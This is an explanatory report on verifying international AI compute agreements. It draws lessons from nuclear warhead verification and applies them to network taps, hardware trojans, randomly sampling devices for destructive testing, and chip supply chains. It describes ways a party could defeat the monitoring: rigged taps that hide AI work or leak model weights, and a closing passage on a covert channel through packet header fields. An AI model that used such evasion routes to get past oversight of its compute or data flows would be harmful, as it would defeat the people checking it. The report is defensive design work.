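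Radiation measurements can distinguish a warhead from a dummy. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the number detected at each energy, called a spectrum, depends on the materials inside the object, their amounts and their arrangement. A rival could use the same spectrum to work out parts of the warhead's design. The inspector therefore needs the instrument to show correctly whether the object is a warhead, and the host, the state that owns the warhead, needs it to reveal nothing else. The host corresponds to the prover in an AI agreement, and the inspector to the verifier.

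Neither the host nor the inspector can accept an instrument just because the other supplies it. A host that builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", the Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton University (2019). An inspector who builds the machine can hide a memory chip or a transmitter inside.

### Authentication and certification

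In arms control, authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that a shared instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In computer security, the word usually means checking a user's identity.) Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe near a nuclear weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets.

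Either test is fairly easy alone. Suppose the inspector brings an honest instrument, and the host's engineers take it into a back room to look for a transmitter. They find none, which satisfies the host, but they have had an hour alone with the circuit board and could have swapped a chip. The inspector now wants to open the instrument in private, and if the host allows that, the host can no longer rely on its own check. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties will insist on the last private inspection, but only one of them can have it.

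The conflict gets worse after the measurement. The inspector has good reason to take the instrument home and examine it, but its memory has held the warhead's spectrum, so the host has good reason never to let it leave.

The two sides' design requirements are closer than this suggests. MacArthur and colleagues started from 14 principles, such as simplicity, open design and complete documentation, and found that each party could do without only two. The inspector doesn't need the instrument to protect secrets if it fails, or to hold none when switched off. The host cares less about tamper-indicating features and access control because the instrument sits in its own building. To address the problem of the last private look at the instrument, MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides develop it together and that the inspector choose at random among several copies. They also assume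 that both parties want the agreement to succeed, a much milder assumption than Cankaya's threat model, which includes colluding governments.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest a way to check an instrument after the host has had it. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a long, secret sequence of random settings and records the outputs. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences. In their example, a host removes a tenth of a warhead's fissile material and alters a software library so that the instrument counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice, but only during the hour of the inspection. A hash of the analysis program would miss this because the program itself has not changed. But the random settings include the system clock, so the sequence can include a time in that hour and expose the extra counts.

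The method detected two kinds of tampering on a real gamma-ray detector. It tests the hardware, firmware and software together, a considerable strength, but it tries only some of the possible settings. It would therefore almost certainly miss a hardware trojan triggered only by one long secret number.

### Inside an information barrier

The usual proposal for protecting the host's secrets is an information barrier, a system that takes the secret measurements but displays only an agreed result. An inspection using one could go as follows.

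The host places the warhead, hidden in a container, about a metre from the detector. Each gamma ray that hits the detector's crystal produces a flash, and a light sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A converter measures the pulse, and a processor adds one to the count for that height. After a few minutes, the counts in memory form the warhead's spectrum, which is secret. Software reduces the spectrum to a yes or a no, and a green or red light comes on outside the enclosure. The enclosure is meant to keep any other signal from getting out, and the memory should lose its contents when the power goes off.

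The software can reach its answer in two ways. In the attribute approach, it compares properties of the object with agreed thresholds, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object's spectrum with one from a reference warhead, which inspectors might pick at random from deployed missiles. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, but a template is a secret that someone has to store between inspections. The attribute approach avoids this problem, and the parties can test it on unclassified material, but it cannot identify a particular type of weapon.

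Either way, the barrier also hides the evidence an inspector would use to check it. A green light looks the same whether it comes from a real measurement or a hidden switch. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) objects that the barrier shifts the problem from the warhead to the software and electronics, which then need checking for spyware and backdoors. Testing the instrument on a known sample helps only a little, because a host who knew which sample was inside could make a rigged instrument give correct readings for the test. The test would take place in the host's building with kilograms of plutonium, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could insert a sample without the host knowing which one it was.

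### What the laboratories built

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed one of the first information barriers, Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), in 1988. It combined a high-resolution detector with an Intel 186 processor and custom software, without a general-purpose operating system. Yan and Glaser class it as a template system, but *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes it as attribute-based. Yan and Glaser also report successful field trials on warheads and components in the 1990s. These trials took place under the US energy and defence departments, so they did not test whether a rival would accept the device.

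Between 1999 and 2001, Sandia National Laboratories adapted CIVET into the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It had two computers in a protective enclosure, one of them on the secret side of the barrier. TRIS reliably identified several types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. The device and the weapons were again both American. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that TRIS reduced each spectrum to only 16 numbers.

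The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The two countries each built a measuring system and showed it to the other. In August 2000, American laboratories demonstrated the American system to Russian officials at Los Alamos. Four computers collected data from the detectors, a fifth combined them, and a simple display showed yes or no for each of six plutonium attributes. MacArthur and colleagues call this approach host-driven, because the host designs, builds and certifies the system, then gives the other side a chance to authenticate it that is often "very constrained".

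The weapons institute at Sarov developed the Russian system, AVNG, with support from two American laboratories. It checked that plutonium was present, that there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material. The initiative ended before the system was ready. The two governments finished it under another agreement and demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov in June 2009. It measured multi-kilogram plutonium reference samples, once in its secure mode and once in an open mode. This let the American side see the system work on known material, but gave little evidence of how it would behave with a real warhead.

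The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first such project to pair a nuclear-weapon state with a state without nuclear weapons. British and Norwegian researchers designed the information barrier together, used a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and published the software and circuit diagrams. To avoid discussing secrets, they practised on a mock bomb containing cobalt-60 and sodium-22. The first prototype could confirm the presence of cobalt-60, and a later one compared two forms of plutonium. Each side could check the design because it had helped make it. However, the parties were allies measuring a mock bomb, so neither had much reason to sabotage the chips.

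In 2011, an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics completed a barrier similar to the one at Los Alamos, also designed to check six attributes of plutonium. If the United States and China ever negotiated over shared AI hardware, both could draw on people who have worked on this problem.

None of these trials tested whether a hostile state had tampered with the electronics. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by vulnerability assessors, predicts that future inspection regimes will suffer from measures that look protective but do little against a malicious adversary. A good demonstration could easily become such a measure.

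### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser complain that earlier projects praised simplicity but mostly failed to deliver it. One American system ran on Windows XP. They instead used an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s. They argue that nobody at the time could have planned a backdoor for an inspection system whose hardware and software did not yet exist. The computer also has very little spare capacity to hide malicious software in.

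The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Its parts are so large that enthusiasts worked out the complete circuit from photographs and built a working replica from separate transistors. Imaging a chip at this scale avoids most of the difficulty of imaging modern chips, although a photograph still would not show altered dopants.

Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to digitise its pulses. At about 2,000 pulses a second, the machine collects 262,144 pulses in two to three minutes and sorts them into 12 broad energy bins. For each bin, it subtracts the template's count from the new count, squares the difference and divides by the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the new measurement has 10,300, that bin contributes 9. The machine adds up all 12 contributions and compares the sum with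 a threshold that the parties would negotiate. In the test, the template came from a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Across 150 measurements of each, the sums for the genuine source and the fake were clearly distinct. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes, which is short enough for a person to read in full.

The main gap in the argument is that it does not establish the chip's age. The 6502 is still in production, so a state could make a new one with a hidden circuit and print an old date on it. Kütt and Glaser proposed looking for ways to confirm a chip's age or to compare its circuit with the known design under an X-ray microscope, but left both to future work. The cards are also new, and one carries a commercial power module chosen mainly for safety.

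Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) add that an old computer still has programmable logic and stored software that someone must authenticate. Their design in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* replaces the computer with about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors. Inspectors can X-ray these, cut them open or test them one by one.

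The instrument sends a pulse of neutrons through the object to a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time gives their energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of a particular energy, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons only from 54 to 58 microseconds and, for comparison, from 95 to 105, where uranium absorbs no more than usual. It blocks the rest of the signal before anything can record it. The ratio of the first count rate to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six standard errors. Only 15 components carry the raw signal, which could reveal secrets.

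Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still sabotage the equipment by substituting a component during manufacture or shipping, and they have no procedure yet for authenticating the detector, the power supply or the cables. But checking 500 visible parts is much easier than checking a modern chip.

### Measurements that never record the secret

Physical zero-knowledge measurement keeps secret information out of the electronics, so they have none to protect. The term comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a version that uses neutrons and small tubes of gel, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

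The gel contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. If the inspector put a row of unprepared tubes behind a warhead and fired neutrons through it, the bubble counts would form a crude picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host privately preloads the tubes with bubbles. Suppose a tube with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles, and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300. The host preloads that tube with 900. A genuine warhead then adds about 300, bringing the total to about 1,200. Every other tube in the row also ends at about 1,200, so the counts show nothing about the inside. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles would push the count to about 1,400, well outside the random variation of about 35.

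The random variation in the counts also reveals nothing about the warhead. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the preload and the measurement match, the final count has a mean and variance of 1,200 whatever the warhead's design, so the inspector could have generated counts with the same distribution without measuring the warhead.

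A dishonest host might preload the tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of tubes for every object, including the reference warhead, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. With ten objects and a 10% chance that a mismatched set passes, a host using its best cheating strategy escapes detection in one round about 19% of the time. Three independent rounds reduce that chance to below 1%.

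The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes, one neutron energy and one viewing angle. It clearly detected a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing one. The result was less decisive when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine object had about a 1% chance of looking that different. The method needs a genuine reference warhead, and it keeps the warhead's design secret only if the host prepares the tubes correctly. A host that cheats therefore risks exposing its own design, which Philippe and colleagues regard as a deterrent.

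Philippe and d'Errico (2020) used a similar gel in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* to show that an object contains no fissile material. They added millions of tiny spheres, which scatter laser light into a pattern unique to each sensor. The inspector privately records some of these patterns before the visit. Afterwards, the host shines a laser at the points and angles that the inspector names and reports the resulting patterns. If a neutron has created a bubble, or the host has swapped the sensor, these won't match the inspector's records. The inspector makes the sensors, and the host can check them by X-raying some and destroying others. The electronics that read the sensor can belong to the host because faking the right patterns is impractical.

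Other groups encrypt the measurement physically. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a cryptographic hash that needs no electronics or software. Kowitt and colleagues place a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam so that the inspector cannot infer the warhead's design from the counts.

### Three decades without an accepted proof

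Cankaya's warning about the three decades spent on mutually trusted electronics is blunter in the blog post *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, which calls the effort a failure. The post quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", without naming the review or its authors. The quotation is not in Kütt and Glaser's article or Yan and Glaser's conference paper, two obvious candidates, and its origin remains unknown.

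Kütt and Glaser write that thirty years of research have not produced an information barrier that a host would allow near classified items and that would also give the inspector high confidence in the result. Philippe and d'Errico maintain that even with complete access to a sensor's electronics, inspectors cannot rule out a hardware trojan. All four were promoting alternatives to modern electronics, so they had a reason to stress their failures. But Vavrek and colleagues, who work on making conventional instruments trustworthy, also call authentication an open problem.

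These statements don't show that the task is impossible, and governments never had to decide whether a finished system was proven well enough to use. Much of the work in the 1990s was for a Russian storage facility at Mayak, where inspectors were to confirm that the plutonium came from weapons. Russia then decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms, and nobody used the attribute measurements there. Yan and Glaser say that most development slowed after the late 1990s. Kowitt and colleagues point out that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. A treaty with a deadline might have led the parties to work harder or to accept less than proof.

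So the history is a good reason not to delay an AI agreement until there is a chip that both sides trust, but it is weaker evidence that two determined governments could never agree on one.

### What carries over to AI hardware

The conflict over who gets the last private inspection applies almost unchanged to AI compute agreements. The prover has to certify a network tap and the verifier has to authenticate it, and either could tamper with it during its own check. Fixed, minimal outputs make sense for both nuclear instruments and network taps, and so does reciprocity. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host to behave better if it will soon be the inspector, as the United States and China would be under an agreement that covered both.

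Old processors like the 6502 can't do the same job in AI verification. A single 100-gigabit link can carry about 1.6 terabytes in the time Kütt and Glaser's machine takes to collect the pulses for one inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such links as typical at the edge of a data centre. Even if a 6502 processed one byte per clock tick, it would be 12,500 times too slow for the link, and computing a hash takes many ticks per byte. Turning light into bits at these speeds already requires a complex signal processor. Recomputation servers are harder still, because they have to run the same large models as the prover's own chips.

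The non-electronic methods carry over only partly to data centres. A bubble detector makes the entire measurement without electronics. The closest equivalent in a data centre is a passive splitter, which both sides can inspect, but it only copies the light, so an electronic device still has to compute the hash.

Tampering is much easier to detect when equipment processes digital data than when it measures radiation. Even without tampering, two radiation detectors never record exactly the same spectrum, so inspectors need statistical thresholds, and a small manipulation can go unnoticed in the noise. Hash circuits that work correctly and receive the same packets must produce identical results, so a one-bit difference is enough to start an investigation.

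The scale is also different. In a warhead inspection, both teams can stand beside one instrument for a few minutes and argue about the result, whereas a tap would run day and night for years. For very large data centres, Cankaya and colleagues suggest perhaps one traffic-processing unit per several thousand AI chips, or dozens for a cluster of 100,000. Cankaya expects the whole system to screen millions of workloads a day, far too many for people to discuss one by one. One benefit of having more devices is that inspectors can take some of them apart.

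## Joint production and random selection of devices

Inspectors can take some devices apart to learn about the rest, but only if the maker could not predict which ones they would choose. It also matters who the maker is. The prover, the verifier, or a neutral third party could build the network taps and recomputation servers, or the prover and verifier could build them together under observation.

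### Who makes the device

A prover that makes its own tap has little reason to fear a leak. But the verifier needs to know that the tap hashes everything on the link, and electrical tests will do little to convince it because the prover also controls the traffic. The prover can simply send a trigger that a tester would need centuries to find by chance. Baker and colleagues think strong hardware checks matter most in this situation, where an untrusted supplier made the equipment and the prover operates it. The verifier would have to take random units apart and compare them with the design files. It can do this in its own laboratory, since a new tap has never carried traffic and holds no secrets.

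If the verifier makes the tap, the prover can likewise take random units apart, and it can also check the tap's output. It knows what traffic went into the tap and controls the cable that comes out, so it can recompute every hash and block anything else, even if it doesn't understand the chips. The remaining dangers are slow leaks through timing and a hidden command that disables the tap. The verifier has to rely on seals and custody to guard against tampering by the prover after delivery. For a tap, this looks like the better of the two single-maker options, because a prover can control what leaves a device more easily than a verifier can detect what the device left out.

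In joint production, engineers from both sides agree on the design and watch every stage of manufacture. Each side relies on its own observers, so a single unwatched stage can undermine its trust in the devices. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could either develop the technology together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish it and pay outsiders who find flaws. They point out that even the United States and China might miss something that a crowd of paid attackers would find. Bounties only help with the design, though, because people who see only the published design cannot find changes the factory made to the chips.

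If a neutral manufacturer makes the devices, neither party is involved in production, so both need to take units apart to check them. Neutrality is also hard to verify. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over the decades, and American and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970. A neutral maker is therefore most useful for preventing either party from openly controlling production, and the devices still need to be inspected. The parties have more makers to choose from for small chips on older processes, which factories in many countries can produce, than for advanced processors, which very few can.

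### Checking a whole system from the chip up

Harack and colleagues describe how two states could verify both the hardware and the code of a system that inspects AI workloads automatically. They rely on two existing techniques for the code. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded. In confidential computing, the chip runs that software in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A rigged chip could sign a false report, so the parties have to verify the hardware before relying on its reports. They can ignore most of the network between two trustworthy machines because encryption protects data in transit.

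Next, the prover shows inspectors that the data centre contains the declared equipment, wired as declared, and nothing else. This takes a lot of inspection at first. Later, inspectors return when the prover wants to replace equipment, when the verifier demands a visit, or at random, and sensors monitor for tampering in between. The parties also have to consider every other way data could leave, such as through power use, heat, sound and radio. Power readings taken a thousand times a second can carry data out of a chip, but totals over longer periods are much safer to share and still show roughly how much computing took place. Finally, devices on the network send the verifier hash commitments to the traffic.

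Harack and colleagues conclude that existing technology makes mutual verification possible, although the systems would need rebuilding so that both sides can check them. That conclusion seems stronger than their argument supports. Every check on the software depends on the chip that runs it. They know of no way to check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and they expect companies and governments to resist building such chips cooperatively. They also leave open whether anyone can make a fast network device that both sides trust. Their fallback is to install two or three independently designed devices and compare the outputs.

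Baker and colleagues list more specific safeguards for taps. Both sides would use the same design, which should be as simple as possible, open source and perhaps jointly developed. The prover would scan the devices for additions, take a random sample apart, oversee manufacture and assembly, and physically limit what the devices can send. The verifier would rely on suppliers it trusts, its own vetting, and tamper-evident enclosures, some of which it would inspect routinely. Baker and colleagues warn that these measures would be difficult.

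A chip's designer can normally sign firmware updates, so it could replace the firmware after both sides had approved it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a device should accept an update only if a set number of named parties have signed it. If a device required signatures from both sides, neither could install new code alone, but either could block an urgent repair.

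### A selection protocol for 500 taps

Suppose the parties need 400 taps. They agree on an open design, and each party keeps hashes of the circuit description, the layout file, the parts list and the firmware. Then they order 500, which leaves 100 for testing and spares.

When the factory finishes the batch, inspectors from both sides number the units. Printed numbers are easy to copy, so each unit also needs a mark that is hard to copy. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a low-tech way to identify chips. The flakes settle at random, and a photograph records the pattern. Both sides sign the list of numbers and photographs, and the 500 taps go into a room that neither side can open alone. The list must be final before the draw, because otherwise the factory could wait to see which numbers are drawn and supply clean units with those numbers.

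For the draw, the parties use the shared coin flip to produce one long random number. Each side feeds it into the same shuffling program on its own computer, so both get the same order. The first 25 taps on the shuffled list go to the prover's laboratory and the next 25 to the verifier's.

The laboratories take the 50 taps apart, compare the boards with the parts list, read the firmware directly from memory, and photograph the chips layer by layer. None of these taps returns to the batch. A party that wanted to stall the agreement could falsely claim to have found a trojan, so observers from the other side should attend, and the laboratories should keep the images and whatever is left of the chips.

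The other 450 stay in joint custody until installation. The data centres get 400, and the remaining 50 are spares, so the parties can replace a broken tap without ordering more and repeating the draw.

### The odds of finding a rigged unit

Let *N* be the number of units in the batch, *k* the number that someone has rigged, and *n* the number that the laboratories destroy. The chance that the destroyed units include at least one rigged unit is

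P(detect) = 1 − C(*N*−*k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible draws that happen to contain only clean units.

| Rigged taps among 500 | 25 destroyed | 50 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 93% | over 99% |

The protocol destroys 50 taps, but a party that trusts only its own laboratory should use the column for 25. The parties would have to destroy 100 taps for each side to get the odds in the column for 50 from its own work alone.

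Sampling is a strong deterrent to widespread tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the more serious threat from states as a backdoor that enters at the design, packaging or foundry stage and spreads through an entire production run. All 500 taps would then contain the backdoor, so a competent laboratory would need to examine only one.

Random inspection is much weaker against a single rigged tap, where the chance of detection is *n*/*N*. To reach 95%, the parties would have to destroy 475 of the 500. The cheater in the earlier example, who stood to gain 10 and lose 100, would break even at a 10% chance of exposure, which the parties would reach by destroying 50 taps. Harack and colleagues likewise say that random inspection constrains a cheat who has to modify a lot of hardware, but is not enough when one modified device can compromise the whole system. They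 add that nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

One rigged tap could be enough for either side to cheat. A verifier that wants to steal model weights needs only one on a link that carries them. A prover that wants to hide work needs one that covers enough AI chips, and a single traffic-processing unit might serve several thousand. Assigning taps to links by a second random draw would make it harder for the verifier to get a rigged tap onto the right link. It would help less against the prover, which could move its hidden work to wherever the rigged tap ended up.

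The parties can improve their odds of catching a rigged tap by continuing to select taps at random after installation. If each year they send a random tenth of the installed taps to a laboratory for destructive testing and replace them with clean ones, a single rigged tap has a 41% chance of being tested within five years, though it may already have served its purpose by then.

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every rigged unit it tests. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding a single rigged tap among 500 falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of finding at least one when fifty are rigged falls from over 99% to about 93%. If the laboratory cannot detect the trojan at all, as with a dopant change that nobody looks for, even destructive testing of the whole batch would find nothing.

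Saving time can conflict with this assumption. Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could work faster by stripping several copies of a chip to different layers and photographing them all at once. Ten copies of a ten-layer chip together give a complete picture, but only if all ten are the same. If only a few units were altered, this method could miss them, because nine layers of each copy go unexamined. If a single rigged tap was altered in one layer, examining 50 taps this way would find it about 1% of the time, instead of 10% with full inspections. The shortcut works for trojans that affect the whole run, but the parties should not count it as 50 full inspections.

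Cost will also limit the sample. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), by a US defence industry working group at NDIA, estimates that destructively comparing a chip with its design would cost $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the chip, and suggests doing it once per lot of wafers. Checking one chip from each of 50 taps would then cost $5 million to $25 million, although repeated work on the same design should be cheaper. This seems affordable for a treaty between two large states, but it is still a reason to put as few different chips as possible in each tap.

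### Observers and records inside the factory

Sampling is weakest at catching a single rigged unit, and observers can reduce the number of ways to rig one. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds more than 2,000 chips of 25 square millimetres, so one wafer could supply all 500 taps. Factories usually move wafers in lots of 25, so the observers might need to follow only one lot for the two or three months it spends in production.

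Observers would start with the masks. NDIA describes how an attacker could copy the design in an ordinary commercial factory, alter it, and feed the altered version back into mask-making. It judges that a separate trusted mask shop gives only partial protection, because the wafer factory can still leak the design. Leaks matter for a secret military chip, but the design of a treaty tap is public, so a mask shop that both sides trust would be more valuable here than it is to the Pentagon. After agreeing on how the foundry may reshape the patterns, observers would compare the masks with the agreed layout and seal them between uses. Replacements for worn masks would need the same check.

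The wafers are harder to watch, because an observer standing beside an implantation machine cannot see which dopants enter the silicon. But the observers can pick a few wafers at random before metal covers the transistors and send them to a laboratory. Factories also monitor the process by measuring small test structures on the wafers. NDIA points out that someone who sabotaged the process would have to keep those measurements normal.

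Factory records can connect these checks. SEMI describes a "digital thread" that follows a chip from raw wafer to final device, with digital signatures on the data and independent audits. But a factory can sign a false record. This would be riskier if the factory had to send both parties a hash of each day's logs, because it could then only falsify a record before it knew which wafers and taps the parties would draw. The false record would also have to match the wafer count, the test measurements and the observers' notes.

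Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from leading foundries such as TSMC and designers such as NVIDIA, because inspectors could learn the trade secrets that keep these companies ahead. The companies' home governments would consider the loss of these secrets an economic risk and possibly a military one. Foundries are reluctant to share data even with their own customers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing*, companies that design chips without making them have lobbied for more data sharing for decades, though acceptance of it is growing as manufacturing becomes more difficult.

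The governments in a treaty would have little commercial leverage over foundries. NDIA describes the US government as a very small customer of the chip industry. It also reports that the requirements of the government's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits secure suppliers, discouraged domestic factories from joining. A single lot of tap chips would matter even less to a foundry. Governments might have to pay far above the market price or order a company to cooperate.

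Baker and colleagues partly answer these objections by suggesting that disclosure may harm companies less than it first appears. Thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips, and customers may value a product that outsiders have checked. The objections are also much weaker for a tap chip made on a fifteen-year-old process, but they apply fully to the processors in recomputation servers, the chips that inspectors are least able to check afterwards.

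### Tiers, neutral authorities and confidential data

Nobody can watch every component this closely, which is why Ilhan and colleagues would reserve the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

NDIA proposed a similar system for American military chips. It recommended three trust levels, based on the harm a compromise would cause and the threats the chip would face in use. The programme that needed the chip would choose the level, and the contractor would submit a plan for meeting it. NDIA expected setting up the rules to take a year and three to five person-years of work. Administering them would then take about two person-years per chip, split between the contractor and the government.

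In a tap, the chip that computes the hashes and the circuits that drive the outgoing link clearly belong in the top tier, while a cooling fan does not. The power supply is a harder case because it could leak data by varying the current or shut the device down. An attacker who knows the tiers will look for a component that the parties rated too low. The parties will also disagree about ratings, since the prover worries about parts that can leak data and the verifier worries about parts that can drop packets. They could sensibly apply the stricter of their two ratings.

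Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral third parties to verify manufacturing, so that a foundry could show its records to one authority instead of a rival government. Past treaties suggest that such bodies fit better when many states take part. Uppsala University (2026) found that states inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral treaties it analysed. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. The figures do not show which arrangement caught more cheating.

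An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably begin with their own inspectors. If more states joined, a neutral body could take over the factory visits and the random draws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and describes an international body that would keep a register of all powerful AI chips, while monitors would watch the factories that can make them, so that nobody could supply a secret data centre.

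The third proposal from Ilhan and colleagues is to share data in ways that protect privacy. In a simple version, the foundry would commit to a log of each production step and open only a random tenth of the logs. The parties would learn little about the process, but they would have only a 10% chance of finding a single falsified step, the same weakness as in the draw of taps.

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) considers using federated learning to train software that looks for trojans in microscope images. The software needs many examples, but companies do not want to share images of their chips. In federated learning, each laboratory trains the software on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model. In general, such changes can still reveal something about the images. A dishonest participant could also train the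 shared model to overlook a particular trojan, so rivals would be unwise to let a jointly trained model make the final decision.

Any method that processes secret factory data on a computer needs a computer that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that confidential disclosure is secure only if the verifier has some other reason to trust that computer. A neutral authority can reduce this problem by keeping the data in a guarded room and having human experts compare the records. This is slow but possible for one lot of wafers.

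### States and companies without their own factories

Washington and Moscow each felt safe enough with domestic chips, according to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, but many parties do not have that option. Dorschel and colleagues point out that most companies that design chips no longer own an advanced factory and have to trust a foundry to follow the layout exactly. Even the Pentagon had this problem in 2017, when the most advanced process in its Trusted Foundry programme was at 32 nanometres, at a single company, and the next best was at 90. The United States and China can both make a simple tap chip at home, but if other states join the agreement, many will not be able to follow Cankaya's rule of trusting only domestic processing chips.

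They could divide a design between two chips from different foundries, so that neither foundry has the whole circuit, and assemble the device at home. NDIA expected this to work for many designs, though it would cost money and reduce performance, but warned that the chip from the untrusted foundry could still contain a trojan. It was much more sceptical of split fabrication, in which one factory makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the upper layers of wiring. Each pair of factories would in effect have to develop a new manufacturing process and share some of their most sensitive information.

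Petrie and Aarne suggest buying processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them, and comparing the results. With three processors, the device can act on a result that two of them produce. A state without a factory could choose suppliers in countries that are unlikely to cooperate with each other. The method fails if two of the suppliers collude. Petrie and Aarne also warn that the method may give one compromised processor more opportunity to sabotage the system.

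A state could also buy field-programmable chips and load its own circuit. Cankaya reports that versions with hardened supply chains already exist and are used in the communication networks of air-defence systems. The buyer still depends on the manufacturer's fixed circuits, though. Small states may find it more practical to join a group that shares one trusted factory and sends its own observers.

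### How long new hardware takes

There will not be enough time for some of these options. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a verification feature to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI. Replacing the chips that lack the feature would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

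A separate device avoids most of that wait because the existing AI chips stay in place. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open, auditable processor block for such a device would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. A team of 20 would need six months to two years for the design, and manufacture, testing and the destructive inspections would take more time. Petrie and Aarne expect a basic tamper-evident enclosure to be ready within one to three years.

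Changes to circuit boards can be quicker. Adding a small controller may take only a few months, although a change that needs scarce parts, such as memory, can take much longer. Firmware changes are faster still, taking perhaps a month or two, and can be made to chips already in data centres. But modern chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the parties need the manufacturer's help. Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Firmware on a proprietary chip is also hard for outsiders to audit.

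Off-the-shelf parts are available immediately, and buying them from ordinary stock makes tampering easier to detect. A manufacturer that does not know which of a million network cards will end up in a tap would have to rig a large share of them, and sampling detects such widespread tampering well. This advantage disappears once the parties publish a parts list and place a special order. Checking the parts still takes time. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four person-years just to assess existing network cards, and Cankaya warns that securing the supply chain for complex signal processors takes years even when only one country has to trust them. If an agreement had to start within a year, its first taps would almost certainly contain chips designed for another purpose.

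## Network taps built without a jointly trusted chip

The two sides can do without a jointly trusted chip if each uses its own processors to check the other's. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a network tap that works this way, the Secure Gateway Device. Passive splitters copy the light that enters and leaves a processor, so a party that distrusts it can repeat the processor's work on its own equipment and compare the results.

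Hashing suits this kind of check because the prover can recompute every hash from its own copy of the traffic. The verifier gets its hashes from a processor it supplied.

### One packet's path

The device sits between the AI servers and the gateway that encrypts outgoing traffic, so the packets that reach it are often still readable. Suppose a server opens a connection to a customer's computer to deliver a report it has written. Each packet has contents, here a piece of the report, and a header with the details needed for delivery.

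The verifier can check the contents later by challenging their hash and having the recomputation servers repeat the work. This does not help with the header, because internet protocols let the sender choose some of its fields. The server typically picks a port number, which identifies the connection, from 28,232 possibilities, and this choice can carry nearly 15 bits of a hidden message. It also picks a 32-bit starting value for numbering the bytes it sends. An outside accomplice who sends 1,000 requests a second, using port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1, can also get about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day into the data centre.

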